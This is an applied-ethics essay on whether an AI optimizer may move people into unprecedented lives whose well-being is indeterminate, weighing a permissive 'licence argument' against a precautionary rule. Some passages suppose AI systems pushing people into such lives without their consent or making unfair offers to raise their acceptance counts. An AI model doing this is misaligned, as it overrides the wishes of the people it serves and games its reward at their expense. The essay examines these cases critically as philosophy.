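# Whether AI should move people into lives whose well-being is indeterminate

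## What it means for a life's well-being to be indeterminate

Well-being, or welfare, is how good a life is for the person who lives it. It differs from moral value, since a gift to charity may be morally good and do nothing for the giver, and from beauty, since a painting may be beautiful although nothing is good or bad for it. People compare lives in well-being whenever they choose a job, bring up a child or argue over a health budget, often without much theory. Lives that nobody has yet lived are harder to compare. An advanced AI system might one day be able to change people's moods, memories, bodies and surroundings so much that the resulting lives resemble little in human experience. For some of these lives, the concept of well-being may not settle whether they are better or worse than the lives people have now. The dispute is about what an AI system may do in such cases.

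### Three accounts of well-being

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp divides theories of well-being into three kinds, following a division that Derek Parfit made standard in 1984. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, and more careful versions consider what the person would want for their life as a whole if they knew all the relevant facts. Objective list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that make a life better even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them.

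These theories seldom differ on how good an ordinary life is. Friendship, for example, brings pleasure, most people want it, and it appears on most lists of goods. Crisp points out that a hedonist and a desire theorist can agree completely on which things make a life good and differ only on why. To separate the theories, philosophers have had to invent strange cases. Robert Nozick's experience machine gives a person the experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it is real. A simple hedonist has no objection to plugging in, but a desire theorist does, because the person wanted to write a novel and never wrote one. John Rawls's grass-counter is a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about her options, whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. On an informed-desire theory this may be the best life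 for her, but on most lists of goods it is a sad waste. Crisp calls such cases "bedrock". Some people find one verdict obvious, others find the opposite obvious, and neither side has much further argument to offer.

Nozick and Rawls could treat these lives as thought experiments, but an optimizer could make lives like them real. An optimizer is a system that searches for the outcome that scores highest on some measure and brings it about, so it would not keep to familiar lives unless the measure rewarded familiarity.

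### Why agreement runs out at the extremes

Scott Alexander explained this pattern in his 2018 Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. He notes that grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. Because different kinds of strength tend to go together, the word "strong" is useful for comparing Mike Tyson with an 80-year-old woman. But it gives no clear answer when we compare two champions, one with the better arm and the other with the better grip.

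Alexander thinks "happiness" works the same way. His evidence is a set of international surveys cited in *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World, and Finns Aren't Happy about It*, a Scientific American article by the Finnish well-being researcher Frank Martela. When pollsters ask people to rate their lives from the worst possible (0) to the best possible (10), the Nordic countries rank highest. When they ask how much positive emotion people feel, the leaders are Latin American countries such as Paraguay, Guatemala and Costa Rica. Togo and Senegal are near the top for the share of people who find their lives meaningful. Finland had the second-highest rate of depression among Western countries in one World Health Organization comparison, though Martela warns that such comparisons have serious shortcomings.

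Some of this is out of date. Gallup's *Happiness Rankings Show Stability and Change* (2026) puts Finland first on the 0-to-10 question for the ninth year running, but Costa Rica, which Alexander contrasted with Finland, has risen to fourth. Denmark is among the top six on that question and also had the highest share of people reporting enjoyment the day before, 93 percent, in the 2024 data behind Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?*, so a country can rank high on both measures. A better-controlled comparison still supports the general point. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 202,898 people in 22 countries to three questions about life in general: the 0-to-10 ladder, satisfaction with life, and how happy the person usually feels. Sweden came second on the ladder but only around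 the middle on the other two, while Indonesia came first on satisfaction and happiness and fifth on the ladder. Even questions that look like paraphrases of one another can rank countries differently, though part of the difference may come from how people in different places use a scale.

The surveys show only that the ingredients of happiness do not always go together. To conclude that the concept is unsettled, Alexander adds a guess about how people learn the word. A child hears her parents call a millionaire with a loving family happy and a prisoner in chronic pain sad. After enough such cases she can use the word, but the cases fit several rules equally well. One child ends up with a rule that gives more weight to how people judge their lives, another with a rule that gives more weight to how much positive emotion they feel. In Alexander's illustration, the first person puts Finland at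 5 and Costa Rica at 4, and the second puts Costa Rica at 5 and Finland at 4.5. Both would say without hesitation that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. He suggests that if the two rules differ only slightly, the two people might agree on 99.9 percent of questions and never find out that they mean different things. Alexander admits that he does not know how children actually learn words, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that past usage fits more than one rule.

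Alexey Guzey, in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, disputes the claim that the ingredients of well-being go together even in the middle. He argues that the most meaningful lives are full of strain, and quotes the head of a start-up who describes soul-crushing pressure but also says the work gives him energy. Perhaps meaning and positive emotion trade off against each other, or have no stable relation at all. Large surveys provide evidence against a trade-off. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a research synthesis of 136 findings, reports an average correlation among individuals of +0.36 between finding life meaningful and being satisfied with it. The correlation was not clearly different in studies that measured how good people feel instead of how satisfied they are. Baselmans and Bartels (2018), in *A genetic perspective on the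 relationship between eudaimonic –and hedonic well-being*, found a correlation of 0.53 between hedonic well-being (pleasure and satisfaction) and eudaimonic well-being (meaning and purpose).

Those figures are positive but fall far short of 99.9 percent agreement. If scores on two measures follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, the chance that both measures put two randomly chosen people in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. That is about 62 percent for *r* = 0.36 and 68 percent for *r* = 0.53, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Noise in survey answers lowers the measured correlations, so the true agreement is probably higher. Guzey still has a point, because confident agreement is mostly limited to comparisons between lives that are far apart, like the millionaire's and the prisoner's. Two ordinary lives of roughly similar quality may already be hard to rank.

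Alexander comes to doubt the strength analogy by the end of his essay. Someone who picks the wrong measure of strength still ends up with a strong person, since a champion of grip also has strong arms. Moral theories taken to their limits diverge much further. A universe of nervous tissue in permanent euphoria might be the best outcome for one kind of utilitarian, but a religious believer would consider it an abomination, nowhere near second best. Alexander compares this to the map of the Bay Area's rapid transit system. Several lines share the route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it makes no difference which train a passenger takes. After West Oakland, the Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Alexander adds that the same split can occur within a single person. His own moral sense was something like "follow the Red Line and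 the Green Line", which is impossible beyond West Oakland.

He used the map to describe morality. Applying it to well-being extends his argument only slightly, because his account of "happiness" has the same structure. The shared route corresponds to the **clear region**, the range of lives that all reasonable ways of understanding well-being rank in nearly the same way. The edge of this region need not be sharp, and how an AI system might detect it is a separate design problem.

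### Indeterminacy, ignorance and equality

Philosophers of vagueness have a definition of indeterminacy, which John Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* explains with colours. The paper compares a reddish orange with a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and colours at the purple end are definitely not. For the colours in between, usage doesn't settle whether they are redder. There are many ways to draw an exact line through this middle zone, which Broome calls sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening.

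The same approach applies to well-being. An **admissible reading** is one way of making "well-being" precise that fits everything settled about how people use the concept. Every admissible reading must rank the millionaire with the loving family above the prisoner in chronic pain, because the reverse ranking would be a misuse of the word. One life is **determinately better** than another if it is better on every admissible reading, and determinately worse if it is worse on all of them. If it is better on some and worse on others, the comparison is **indeterminate**, and no fact settles which life is better.

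Indeterminacy differs from ignorance. Nobody knows whether the number of blades of grass on Harvard's lawns is odd or even, but it is one or the other, and someone could find out by counting. An indeterminate comparison between two lives has no settled answer even for someone who knows everything about both, because the readings apply different standards to the same facts. Ignorance and indeterminacy can occur together. An AI system might not know what a new life would be like, and might also not know whether the readings agree about it.

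Some philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, hold that such indeterminacy is only ignorance. On their view, vague words have sharp boundaries, but nobody can know where they are because slightly different habits of speech would have put them somewhere else. Tom Dougherty reports in *Vague Value* (2013) that many others find it incredible that anything as messy as ordinary usage could fix such exact boundaries.

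Alexander makes a related concession, that the problem arises only for ethical subjectivists like himself, who think that ethics has to do with our own conception of morality. An ethical naturalist, who takes moral facts to be facts about the natural world, can "just do the thing that's actually ethical". Dougherty explains how that could work. "Orangutan" may pick out a natural kind with a precise boundary even though no biologist could ever locate it, because the world sets the boundary and our usage only has to come close. If goodness were part of the structure of the world in the same way, moral words might have precise boundaries too, and a realist about well-being could say the same of "better off". But realism does not guarantee precise boundaries. Russ Shafer-Landau, whom Dougherty cites, defends moral realism while allowing that some moral properties have indeterminate boundaries.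 And if several overlapping kinds are equally natural and fit our usage equally well, nothing in the world determines which one we mean. Alexander therefore concedes too much. Only some realists escape the puzzle, and if they escape it because there are precise boundaries that nobody can find, they must still decide what to do without knowing where those boundaries are.

Indeterminacy also differs from equality. If two lives were exactly equal in well-being, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better life, just as a gram added to one side tips a balanced pair of scales. Indeterminate comparisons do not tip so easily. Sartre's wartime student, who must either stay with the mother who needs him or leave to join the Free French, does not find the question answered when the boat to Britain becomes a little safer. (His question is what it would be best to do, which is broader than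 his own well-being, but the structure is the same.)

*Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011) contrasts two accounts of cases like the student's. On Joseph Raz's account, it is false that the first option is better, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equal. On Broome's, it is indeterminate which of these holds. So someone who says that the new life is worse has said something false on Raz's account, but something true on some sharpenings and false on others on Broome's. Broome supports his account by noting that as the student's chances of reaching Britain improve, the case for leaving seems to strengthen steadily. Vagueness explains this, since leaving comes out better on more and more sharpenings, whereas Raz's account has a middle range of chances over which nothing seems to change. Broome himself regards this argument as inconclusive as a purely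 formal point. This report uses "indeterminate" in Broome's sense.

### Lives A, B and D

Suppose that there are exactly two admissible readings of well-being. One scores a life by its felt experience, and the other by the person's relationships and agency, meaning their part in running their own life. Life A is an ordinary good life with work, friends and a fair share of worry. Life B, which an AI system has optimized, is close to unbroken delight, but its attachments are shallow and the system makes most of the decisions. Life D is as unlike anything in history as Life B is, perhaps with centuries of good health, deeper friendships than people now have time for, and more decisions to make.

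| Life | Felt experience | Relationships and agency | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary good life) | 60 | 60 | |
| B (optimized life) | 90 | 40 | Indeterminate |
| D (another unprecedented life) | 95 | 80 | Determinately better |

The numbers are illustrative, the two scales need not share a unit, and only the order within each column matters. Adding the columns would put B ahead of A by 130 to 120, but it assumes that a point on one scale is worth exactly a point on the other, which amounts to a third reading of well-being. B comes out ahead if a point of relationships and agency is worth less than one and a half points of felt experience, and behind if it is worth more. D is better than A at any exchange rate. The example also passes the test that distinguishes indeterminacy from equality. If A improves to 61 on both scales, it is still worse than B on the first reading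 and better on the second.

Life D is included because novelty and indeterminacy are easily confused. An **unprecedented life** is one so unlike past human lives that few settled judgments of well-being cover it. B and D are both unprecedented, but only B's comparison with A is indeterminate. Although nobody has judged a life like D before, D is better than A on both readings that fit our existing judgments. Indeterminacy can also arise between familiar options. Sartre's student faced two courses of action that people in wartime understood well, but the comparison between them was still unsettled.

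The verdict on D depends on the two readings being the only admissible ones. Adding a reading can never make an indeterminate comparison determinate, but it can make a determinate one indeterminate. If a third admissible reading rated lives by their continuity with the person's past, and D did badly on it, D's comparison with A would also be indeterminate. But a reading must fit settled usage to be admissible, and one that rated lives lower merely for being novel would struggle to do so, since people readily agree that anaesthesia and literacy made lives better when they were new. This weakens the argument, which someone suspicious of all radical change might make, that such a reading is always available.

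Suppose that an AI system could move a person from A to B, and that D is out of reach. Crisp notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself, so someone can hold a demanding view of what makes a life good and still forbid all interference in other people's lives. Even so, if B were determinately worse than A, that would be a clear objection to the move, and if it were determinately better, that would be a clear reason in favour. Since B is neither determinately worse nor determinately better than A, we have neither the objection nor the reason. May the AI system still move the person to B?

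## The case that nothing is lost where no fact makes a life worse

The simplest argument for answering yes, the licence argument, is that if no fact makes a life worse, nothing is lost by moving someone into it.

1. A change harms a person only if it makes their life worse for them.
2. When the comparison between the old life and the new one is indeterminate, no fact makes the new life worse.
3. So the change does the person no harm.
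4. Rights and consent aside, an agent may make any change that harms nobody.
5. So, rights and consent aside, an AI system may move a person from A to B.

Premise 1 treats harm as comparative. A dentist who hurts a patient for an hour but spares them years of toothache has not harmed them overall, because their life goes better than it otherwise would have. Premise 2 follows from the definition of an indeterminate comparison. Premise 4 rests on the liberal idea that an action is objectionable only if someone has a complaint against it. Because the argument sets aside rights and consent, it can show only that well-being gives no reason against the move. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient, for example, wrongs her even if the operation does her good. The argument also assumes that the move affects nobody else.

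If it is unsettled whether B is worse than A, it is also unsettled whether the move harms the person. To conclude that the move does no harm, a defender has to add that only a determinate worsening counts as harm, which critics can dispute. Some moral rules might work that way. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Robert Williams (2017) mentions a possible rule against breaking promises that lapses when it is borderline whether anyone made a promise. He also mentions the opposite kind of rule, which forbids bringing about any outcome that is not determinately free of the relevant badness. Both kinds of rule are coherent, so a defender has to argue for the permissive one.

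The licence also applies only when there is no fact about whether someone is worse off. In the same article, Williams imagines Alpha entering a virtual-reality simulation of her perfect life, similar to Nozick's experience machine. He presents the doubt about whether this is good for her as uncertainty about which theory of value is correct. If one theory is correct, there is a fact about whether Alpha is worse off, and a system that relied on the licence argument might harm her without knowing it. For the same reason, anyone who agrees with Timothy Williamson that vague words have hidden sharp boundaries has to reject premise 2.

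No philosopher seems to have published the licence argument about unprecedented lives, but several have defended something close to one of its steps in writing about other subjects.

### Questions without answers

Derek Parfit argued that some questions about personal identity are empty, meaning that they have no answer and that someone who can't answer them isn't missing any fact. Course notes from Pomona College illustrate this with the question of whether a table is still the original after a carpenter has replaced many of its parts. Once we know which parts are original, there is nothing more to find out. Parfit made the same point about people by imagining surgeons who gradually replace a person's cells and memories with ones like Greta Garbo's. After a few replacements the patient is still the same person, and after nearly all of them the patient is not. Somewhere in between, "Would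 it still be me?" has no answer, even for someone who knows exactly which cells and memories remain.

In his 1971 article *Personal Identity*, Parfit argued against the belief that we cannot answer important questions, such as whether someone survives or is responsible, unless the question about identity has an answer. He also suggested, without pursuing it, that our puzzlement about such cases may be "only the bafflement of our concern".

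A defender of the licence argument can treat Life B the same way. Suppose we know how much delight it contains, how shallow its attachments are and which decisions the AI system makes. If the comparison with A is still indeterminate, asking whether B is *really* worse is like asking whether the table is really the original one. Our dread of B would be a fact about us, not evidence of a hidden loss.

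But Parfit had another reason not to worry about missing answers. As Uzquiano explains in *What Matters in Survival*, Parfit held both that identity may be indeterminate and that it is not what matters in survival. What matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, such as lasting memories and intentions. In his case My Division, surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with that person's memories. Replying to Anthony Brueckner, Parfit (1993) wrote that the question of what would happen to him "would have no answer", but that his relation to each of the two people could still contain what matters. Someone facing division can therefore stay calm, because what they care about is settled. But with Life B, the missing answer is about well-being, which is itself one of the things people care about.

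Peter Carruthers makes a similar pair of claims about animals. In his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds* he argues that no fact settles whether animals have phenomenal consciousness (whether it is like anything to be a monkey or a salmon), and that this does not matter. He starts from global workspace theory, on which a perception is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to the systems for reporting, reasoning and reflection. In humans, as Carruthers explains in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a state either reaches that broadcast or does not. Other animals have some of these systems and lack others, so their minds resemble ours only in part. Yet he thinks it makes no sense to call a state partly conscious, and that nothing in our use of the concept fixes how much resemblance is enough, so any boundary would be one we stipulated.

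Carruthers adds another reason in *The Positive Semantic Argument*. Someone moving to a new city likes a neighbourhood and decides that it is the sort of place to live, without being able to say what sort that is. Whether another neighbourhood is of that sort depends on how a person with the same dispositions would judge it. To find out in this way whether a monkey has experiences like ours, we would have to give it our capacity to reflect on our own states, and then it would no longer have a monkey's mind. Unprecedented lives may raise a similar problem. To ask how Life B would strike people like us, we have to imagine someone with our outlook living it, and that person might not be living Life B. Carruthers doubts that his puzzle is a matter of vagueness, so this indeterminacy would not come from conflict between admissible readings.

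He thinks none of this matters because, on his theory, consciousness is not an extra ingredient that some minds contain. Someone who knew everything about how a monkey's mind works would have nothing left to learn about it, and calling the monkey conscious would only put it in a category. One could say the same of well-being. Once we have listed the delight, the friendships and the decisions in a life, ranking it against another life only adds a label. On this version, a person who goes from A to B gains 30 points of felt experience and gives up 20 points of relationships and agency, and there is no third quantity, overall well-being, that they also lose. This is probably the best defence of the step to "no harm", though its defenders have to admit that the person gives something up.

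Carruthers, however, does not conclude that we may treat animals as we like. In slides, Carruthers (2018) urged his audience to stop asking whether animals are conscious, because the question distracts from how their minds work and how much such minds matter morally. The abstract of *Does consciousness matter?*, a chapter of his book *Human and Animal Minds*, challenges theorists of animals' moral status to detach their theories from assumptions about consciousness. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description of the book, concern for animals can rest on sympathy instead. The underlying reason, according to Simon's review of the book, is that Carruthers thinks consciousness is not what matters morally.

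Someone who applies this reasoning to Life B therefore has to claim that well-being is not what matters either, but that its ingredients are. It is then unclear why harm should depend on overall well-being, as premise 1 requires. If harm depended on the ingredients, moving to B would harm the person in one respect and benefit them in another.

Critics dispute both of Carruthers's claims. The reply *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* accuses him of a double standard, because he holds that science cannot overturn the view that consciousness is all-or-nothing but expects it to overturn the view that consciousness is determinate. It also argues that he dismisses too early the possibility that consciousness depends on a core broadcast mechanism, which other animals might share. Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, calls his view nihilism.

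### What one may do when neither option is better

A more direct argument for the licence starts from choice. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Luke Elson describes Katie, who lives in Sweden and wants a holiday in North America. Seeing polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, would be exciting but expensive, while the beaches of Florida would be cheaper but duller. Elson argues that it is indeterminate which holiday is better for her, which is what he means by calling the options incommensurable. He then defends the Arbitrary Choice Thesis, which says that someone choosing between incommensurable options by the value in question may choose either. If Churchill is no better than Florida, he asks, how could it be wrong to choose Florida? The licence argument applies the same reasoning to whole lives.

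The philosopher Ruth Chang disagrees about some of these choices. She accepts that a player sorting people into "bald" and "not bald" piles may flip a coin over a borderline man. But she thinks a player deciding whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative may not, because there are still arguments to have. Elson replies that if two fully informed players agree that neither artist is more creative, they have no arguments about creativity left to make. He then compares two more similar cases. In both, a university has one place left, and one applicant has test scores about 5 percent better while the other has done somewhat more volunteering. The admissions staff have been told either to admit the best candidates or to apply a vaguely worded rule about scores and hours. Elson thinks that either way they have to pick someone and may do so arbitrarily.

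But the thesis is in tension with his own assumption that an option is permissible exactly when it is at least as good as every alternative. If it is indeterminate whether Florida is at least as good as Churchill, then it should also be indeterminate whether Katie may choose Florida, yet according to the thesis she may. The real support for the thesis is practical, since she has to do something and no determinate reason favours either holiday.

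In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams (2011) accepts that when a choice depends on an indeterminate matter, one course of action is right and the other wrong, but it is indeterminate which is which. He calls either choice "weakly permissible", meaning that an observer who takes no side on indeterminate matters is in no position to call it wrong. He compares this to decriminalising something without legalising it.

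Williams's main moral example is the closest in this literature to an AI system acting on someone else. Doctors and relatives must decide whether to switch off a patient's life support. They should switch it off if the patient is already dead, but doing so would be very bad if the patient is alive. If they are uncertain which is true, they should most likely keep it on. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams's theory makes both choices weakly permissible. An AI system could likewise move a person from A to B or leave them in A, and a neutral observer could fault neither choice. Someone who ranks lives by relationships and agency is not neutral, though, and could still say that the system had made the person worse off.

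Williams's theory has an odd consequence for anyone who wants to go slowly, because moving a person halfway from life A to life B can be definitely wrong even when moving them all the way is weakly permissible. On this theory, an act is definitely wrong if it falls short of the best however the concept of well-being is made precise. Suppose there are only two ways to make it precise, one based on felt experience and the other on relationships and agency. If the halfway life scores 75 on the first and 50 on the second, B beats it on the first and A beats it on the second. The halfway move therefore falls short on both, while the move to B is best on the first. Some readers will see this as a reason to doubt the theory.

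Williams (2012) defends a bolder-sounding thesis in *Indeterminacy and normative silence*. He wanted to explain why indeterminacy prompts such different reactions in different fields, and why philosophers cannot agree on the right reaction to borderline cases. He proposes that indeterminacy is characterized by "alethic normative silence", where "alethic" means having to do with truth. Normally people should believe a claim if it is true and not believe it if it is false. If a claim is indeterminate, this norm neither requires nor forbids believing it, so people can react in different ways without violating it.

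A defender of the licence argument would like to extend it from belief to action, so that if nothing settles whether B is worse, nothing forbids the move. But even if the norm of belief neither requires nor forbids believing that B is worse, a separate moral rule could still forbid moving people. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), Williams is wary of assuming that a response that suits one case of indeterminacy suits them all.

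Matti Eklund replied that the thesis of Williams's 2012 paper can be understood in two ways. It may amount to the traditional view, which Williams meant to reject, that "indeterminacy" is a label for several different phenomena. Or it may be as radical as it sounds, in which case Williams's arguments do not adequately support it. Neither reading helps the licence argument much. If the label covers several phenomena, defenders of the licence argument still have to show that the indeterminacy of well-being is of a kind that leaves people free to choose.

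### The argument from symmetry

A defender can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing moving with staying. Someone might want to forbid AI systems from moving people from their current life, A, into Life B because the move would be bad for them. That reason requires A to be better than B, and no fact makes it better. Well-being therefore supports a ban on moving no more than it supports a duty to move. Replying that we cannot be sure B isn't worse treats indeterminacy as ignorance, and we could equally say that we cannot be sure A isn't worse.

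Suppose instead that an AI system could move people from B to A. They would gain closer relationships and more say over their lives, but lose much of their delight. If indeterminacy were enough to forbid a move, it would forbid this one too, so the ban would protect whichever life people happened to have. Differences in well-being cannot justify that, because the comparison between A and B is indeterminate in both directions. Supporters of a ban need some other reason, such as the value of caution or the wishes of the person concerned.

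By the same reasoning, if no fact makes B better than A, then well-being gives an optimizer no reason to move anyone from A to B, and its designers cannot call the result an improvement. The optimizer will often seem to have a reason because it maximizes a definite score, which its designers have to choose. A system that scores felt experience counts the move from A to B as a gain of 30 points, while one that scores relationships and agency would move people from B to A and count a gain of 20.

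The argument from symmetry to permission also assumes that people may do whatever there is no reason against. This is easy to accept for a choice of holiday and harder for changes to someone else's mind. In one of Williams's cases in *Vagueness as Indecision*, the staff of a paint shop may shelve a tin of reddish-orange paint with the reds or the oranges on a whim. But in his other case, whether a court counts an old man as the same person as a young war criminal of sixty years earlier may decide whether he goes to prison. Williams points out that moral and political norms can make it wrong to classify a borderline case in a particular way.

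### Choosing, offering and pushing

The licence argument could support the conclusion that a person may choose Life B, that an AI system may offer it, or that an AI system may push people into it.

The argument that people may choose B for themselves needs only the indeterminate comparison and the Arbitrary Choice Thesis. The premise about harm hardly matters, since most people think adults may take some risks with their own lives. Elson defends the thesis for choices like Katie's. Williams's 2014 paper supports something similar with a science-fiction case. Alpha is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, will be Alpha. If Alpha pays about 100 dollars now, Omega will receive thousands, but Alpha cares only about himself. If he had a 50 percent chance of survival, he could calculate an average, and with Williams's illustrative numbers investing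 would score 0 and refusing −40. If his survival is indeterminate, Williams sees no such way to combine the possibilities. He develops a theory on which a rational Alpha chooses on a whim, sometimes investing and sometimes refusing. Neither philosopher discusses lives like B, but their views extend fairly easily to someone who wants such a life.

The case for letting an AI system offer B needs two more premises. It must be true that giving people an option they may take does not wrong them, and that the offer is fair, meaning that the system describes both lives accurately and leaves A as it was for anyone who refuses. A system rewarded for the number of people who accept might well make unfair offers.

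Repeated offers cause a separate problem, which Elson calls value-pumping. Suppose the person accepts B, and the system then offers a life slightly worse than A, with 59 on both scales. In each swap it is indeterminate which life is better, so the Arbitrary Choice Thesis allows each one. Yet the person ends up determinately worse off than they started. Chang proposes that someone who has chosen B over A may not later choose the worsened A over B, and Williams also holds that arbitrary choices constrain later ones. Elson finds Chang's restriction ad hoc, but admits that he has no convincing theory of his own. An AI system that makes many offers would need permission for the whole series, which permission for each swap does not provide. No one seems to have argued in print even that making an offer is permissible, though this is a natural extension of the freedom to choose.

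The case for pushing people into B depends on every step of the licence argument, including the doubtful step from "no fact makes it worse" to "no harm". It also assumes that people are as free to settle an indeterminate matter for someone else as that person is to settle it for themselves. Williams's life-support case comes closest, since doctors and relatives decide for the patient. But the patient cannot decide, and Williams claims only that both courses are weakly permissible. A person living Life A can say what they want. If they would refuse B, then the rights and consent that the licence argument sets aside are most of what is at stake. Elson allows that there may be pragmatic reasons to be wary of flipping coins when the moral stakes are high, although he does not think this implies a non-arbitrary way to choose. None of these philosophers defends pushing people into lives like B.

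## The case for staying where judgments of well-being are clear

According to the precautionary argument, an optimizer should keep people's lives in the clear region, where admissible readings of well-being largely agree. An AI system that followed this rule could still cure someone's arthritis. It could not move them from Life A to Life B, but it could move them to Life D, because D is better on both readings, however strange it looks.

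No philosopher seems to have defended this rule for whole lives, but debates about vagueness, moral uncertainty and the creation of AI systems supply reasons for it that don't depend on one another. Someone who doubts that an indeterminate harm is as objectionable as a risk of harm might still think that the licence argument leaves out how much is at stake, or that nobody is in a position to apply it.

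### Moral safety

A hunter who sees a bush move may not shoot if there might be a child behind it, even if only a deer turns out to be there. This follows from the principle of moral safety, which says that if it would be wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. In a footnote to *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams describes how someone might extend the principle from risk to indeterminacy, which gives the rule mentioned earlier against bringing about any outcome that is not determinately free of the relevant badness. He cites an essay in which Roy Sorensen discusses vagueness and the ethics of abortion. There, the argument would be that killing a person is wrong, that no fact settles whether a fetus at a certain stage is a person, and that killing it is therefore wrong too. The extended principle also forbids moving someone from life A to life B, because it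 is not determinate that the move wouldn't make them worse off.

Extending the hunter case to indeterminate comparisons needs a separate argument. The hunter's shot is wrong because there is a real chance that a child is behind the bush, and he could find out by looking. If the comparison between A and B is indeterminate, there is no chance that B is in fact worse, and there is nothing to find out.

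One of Williams's examples provides some of that support. Suppose you have promised to bring something blue to a bower bird, a species that collects blue objects, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. You can see both colours clearly, so there is no risk in the ordinary sense, yet you should obviously bring the spoon. Williams's explanation is that someone who chose the fork would have to judge arbitrarily that it counts as blue, and could just as easily have judged the opposite. Someone who relies on such judgments when a clear option is available is unreliable, and he regards that as a fault in the person, although on his theory bringing the fork is still permissible. This is weaker than the extended principle, but it may be enough for an AI system. Its designers cannot review every decision it makes about millions of people, so they have good reason to care whether the process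 behind the decisions is reliable.

Leaving the person in A is like bringing the spoon if the duty is to avoid making them worse off, because staying clearly fulfils that duty and moving them to B is a borderline case. But if the duty is to do whatever is best for them, leaving them in A is a borderline case too, and the choice is like one between two greenish-blue forks. Moral safety therefore favours staying only if the duty not to make people worse off is stricter than the duty to improve their lives. Most people accept a distinction of this kind, and blame a doctor who gives a healthy patient a harmful drug more than one who fails to offer a drug that would have made the patient a little fitter. Many consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reject the distinction.

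The extended principle is also too strict as it stands. Parents who move a ten-year-old from a village to a city may give her better schools but take her away from close friends, and it may be indeterminate which childhood is better for her. Hardly anyone thinks the move is wrong for that reason. The principle is easier to accept where choosing a clear option means giving up little. Williams mentions Sorensen's question of how much blood one can take from a person without acting wrongly. Some amounts between a drop and a lethal quantity are borderline, and a nurse can easily take less. She still needs a margin, because the line between clear and borderline amounts is itself vague.

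### Unequal stakes

Moral safety and the licence argument both treat every indeterminate worsening alike. Suppose the optimizer can also create Life E, which scores 100 on felt experience and −80 on relationships and agency. The person in E lives in constant ecstasy, but the system decides everything they do, and they have come to hate the people they used to love. Until now only the order of the scores within each column has mattered, but for E the zero point matters too, so let zero stand for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Lives A, B and D are then good on both readings, while E is extremely good on one and extremely bad on the other.

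| Life | Felt experience, compared with A | Relationships and agency, compared with A | Overall comparison with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +30 | −20 | Indeterminate |
| D | +35 | +20 | Determinately better |
| E | +40 | −140 | Indeterminate |

The licence argument applies to E as much as to B. By its reasoning, the move to E does no harm, because the readings disagree and so no fact makes E worse than A. Even stranger, the argument from symmetry implies that if someone were already living Life E, differences in well-being would give nobody a reason to get them out. An optimizer that scored felt experience would also choose E (100) over D (95), even though D is the only life on offer that is determinately better than A. The licence argument gives no grounds for objecting, because the comparison between E and D is also indeterminate.

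The difference between B and E does not depend on how many points of one scale are worth a point of the other. E's gain in felt experience is a third larger than B's, but its loss of relationships and agency is seven times as large. If one assumes an exchange rate, E is better than A only if a point of relationships and agency is worth less than two-sevenths of a point of felt experience. For B the threshold is one and a half points.

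A rule that counts readings but ignores the sizes of gains and losses will miss this. Williams surveys a theory on which truth comes in degrees, so that a claim is truer the more sharpenings make it true. An agent should then choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. If two readings have equal weight, moving to B ties with staying in A at one half, and so does moving to E. Williams acknowledges that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, which is to choose the option most likely to be right, is known to be wrong. In an example by Frank Jackson, a doctor has one drug that will certainly relieve a patient's skin complaint and two others that she can't tell apart, one of which would cure it completely and the other kill the patient. She should prescribe the first drug, although she knows that it is not the best one. If the size of a possible loss matters when the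 doctor doesn't know the facts, it is hard to see why it should stop mattering when the concept of well-being doesn't settle which option is better.

A defender of the licence argument could reply that E shows only that the first reading is not admissible. Ranking E above A might be a misuse of "well-being", as ranking the prisoner in chronic pain above the millionaire with the loving family would be. In that case E is determinately worse than A, and the licence never applied to it. This is a good reply, but it requires ruling out simple hedonism, which has had serious defenders for centuries, and a committed hedonist would accept E. It also makes the licence argument depend entirely on which readings count as admissible. If an AI system's list of readings wrongly included simple hedonism, nothing else in the argument would stop it from moving people into E.

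### Mistaking an unknown fact for a missing one

As the case of Alpha's virtual-reality simulation showed, a system that relies on the licence argument may harm someone without knowing it if it judges a comparison indeterminate when the comparison has an answer. A system that makes the opposite mistake, assuming there is an unknown answer when there is none, may leave someone in A for no reason. But by the licence argument's own standard this does no harm, since no fact makes A worse than B.

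Jacob Ross's argument in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006) might turn this into a general rule. Ross asks what someone should do if they suspect that nothing is better or worse than anything else. Suppose a runaway trolley can go left or right. On an ordinary moral theory, sending it left is better, while on nihilism neither choice is good or bad. If you give some credence to both, the ordinary theory gives you a reason to send it left and nihilism gives you no reason to send it right, so you should send it left even if you are 99.9 percent sure that nihilism is correct. Ross concludes that we should ignore theories of this kind when deciding, however probable they are. For relatively deflationary theories, on which the options differ only slightly in value, he thinks that whether to set one aside depends on how probable it is and how much difference it makes which option one chooses.

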